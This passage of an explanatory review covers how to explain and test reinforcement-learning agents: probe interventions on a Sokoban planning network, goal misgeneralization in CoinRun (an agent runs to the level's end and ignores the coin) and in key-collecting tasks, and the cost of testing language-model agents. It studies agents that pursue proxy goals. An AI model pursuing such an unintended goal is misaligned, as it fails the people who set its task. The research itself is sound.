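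To test whether the plans affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long route. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares on the short route, and a direction that pointed along the long route. The table gives the share of levels that the agent then solved by the long route.

| Layer changed | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
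|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results for random probes varied widely, but the trained probes did much better in almost every comparison. This is good evidence that the plans influence what the agent does, at least on levels designed for the test.

Harder levels gave weaker results. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports that changing a box's planned direction altered its movement as intended in 49.3% of cases. This rose to 82.5% when any of the three other directions counted, provided that it did not obviously ruin the level. Changing the agent's own planned direction worked in only 7.1% of cases, possibly because the change affected a single square while the rest of the network still held the old plan.

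The two groups also disagree about how the agent arrives at a plan. Bush and colleagues saw the agent drop routes that turned out to be blocked and took this as a sign that it evaluates its plans. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a stored value for each plan and found none. They conclude, with low confidence, that it does not compare several complete plans and pick the best.

In later work, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced the plan to 59 of the network's 96 channels, which they identified as carrying future paths. They erased what these channels had stored from earlier steps and let the network recompute them from the current board. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels. They also used their account to control the agent. Multiplying the strength of the path-extending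 connections by 1.4 helped an agent trained on 10 by 10 boards solve a 40 by 40 level.

### What the board alone would miss

The whole board is visible in *Sokoban*, but it does not fully determine the agent's moves. The agent sometimes walks in a circle and returns to exactly the same board before it continues. Taufeeque and colleagues found that its plans change 60% faster during these cycles, which suggests that the agent is gaining time to compute. To leave a cycle, it must make a different move on a board it has already seen. Any abstraction of the board puts both visits in the same class, so a rule that gives one action per class must be wrong about at least one of them.

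Such an explanation would also miss the agent's later goals. "It moved left because the left square was free" may be true, but the agent may have moved there to push a box down a corridor twenty steps later. Changing the board can show that the corridor matters, but not whether the agent had already stored a route or worked one out at that moment.

The best reply is to count the memory as part of the state. If m is the content of the memory, the policy is π(a | s, m), and for a deterministic agent the pair (s, m) fixes the action. But the *Sokoban* agent's memory contains 19,200 unnamed numbers, so the user must again learn the factors. The probes help by reducing this memory to one of five labels per square for each of the two facts, a state abstraction that interventions support. However, this depends on someone guessing the right concepts, and the probes could miss a plan stored in an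 unexpected form. Even the detailed study of channels left 21 of the 96 unlabelled.

Before trying to interpret an agent's memory, a tester can check whether the memory affects its actions by showing the agent the same frame with memories from different runs. If the actions often differ, an explanation based on the frame alone is incomplete.

### The right trigger and the wrong goal

Someone may identify what triggers each of an agent's actions and still be wrong about its goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this in trained agents. In *CoinRun*, a video game with randomly generated levels, the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right. When Langosco and colleagues put it elsewhere,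 the agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

"It jumped because there was an obstacle ahead" is correct for this agent, and removing the obstacle would confirm it. The same explanation would be correct for an agent that wanted the coin. Training levels cannot separate the two goals, as Bayes' rule makes clear:

P(coin | run) / P(end | run) = [P(run | coin) / P(run | end)] × [P(coin) / P(end)].

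If both goals make every training run equally likely, the first ratio on the right is 1, and no number of runs would change the odds.

More than two goals may also fit the same behaviour. The agent could have been heading for the tall wall at the end of the level, and Langosco and colleagues needed further experiments to support "move right" over "move to the wall". In another test, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, although the training reward did not favour colour over shape.

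A goal can also start as a means to something else. In a third game, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every key made sense. When keys became plentiful, the agent often collected all of them before it opened the remaining chests, although this only delayed the reward.

*CoinRun* also exposes a weakness of explanations based on predicted reward. The agents had an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates future reward, and Langosco and colleagues found that the two learned different substitutes for the coin. An explanation based on the critic's estimates could therefore describe the critic accurately but be wrong about why the agent moves. This problem doesn't affect agents that choose the action with the highest estimated value, as in reward decomposition.

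Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that training with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained with the coin always on the right learned to pursue the coin itself after further practice on the new levels without reward information.

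These remedies produce a different agent, but the same variation is just as useful for explaining the original one. Moving the coin is an ordinary intervention, and testing the agent on a single batch of altered levels would have exposed the fault, but it is hard to think of that test beforehand. A tester could start by listing the features that never varied independently in training, such as the coin and the right-hand end of the level, and then separate them one pair at a time, though the list would omit any feature that nobody noticed.

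### Evidence from larger agents

Most of the evidence for these methods comes from small agents and simple worlds.

| Work | What it studied | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | agents in a toy task and Atari games | a 4 by 4 grid; 84 by 84 images |
| Kekić and colleagues | simulated control | a pendulum; a robot arm with four joints |
| *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* | pole balancing, betting problems and small games | mostly a handful of variables |
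| Taufeeque and colleagues | a *Sokoban* agent | 1.29 million parameters |
| *Parasite Features* | language models doing grammar and addition | up to 8 billion parameters |

The last row shows that researchers can intervene inside much larger networks, but those networks predicted a word or a number rather than choosing a series of actions to earn reward. None of the five studies explains a language-model agent trained by reinforcement learning. Bush and colleagues mention DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained mainly in this way, because it revises its reasoning much as their agent revises its plans. They compared only its behaviour and did not examine its internal activity. They also found signs of planning in an agent playing a small version of *Pac-Man* and in a *Sokoban* agent with a different kind of network. They still consider it an open question whether a generic agent can learn to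 plan in a generic environment.

Some of the methods would be hard to use on a language-model agent. The control experiments by Kekić and colleagues used 10 million episodes each, which would take 19 years to run continuously if each episode lasted one minute. Methods that need every transition probability are infeasible when the state is several pages of text.

Changing the input and rerunning the agent is more realistic. A tester could delete one sentence from the agent's instructions and see whether it still takes the same action. Such agents often choose their words partly at random, so each version of the instructions needs many runs. Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in how often the agent takes an action requires about 390 runs of each version, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. If the instructions have 50 sentences, there are 1,225 pairs of sentences to delete, and testing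 them all would take nearly half a million runs.

A language-model agent that writes down its reasoning is easier to test than the *Sokoban* agent in one respect: its notes become part of its input for the next step, so a tester can edit them. If changing a written plan does not change what the agent does, the plan was not a cause of the action in that case. The cause may then be in the rest of the text or in the network's internal activity, where the problems with learned factors and flexible maps apply again.
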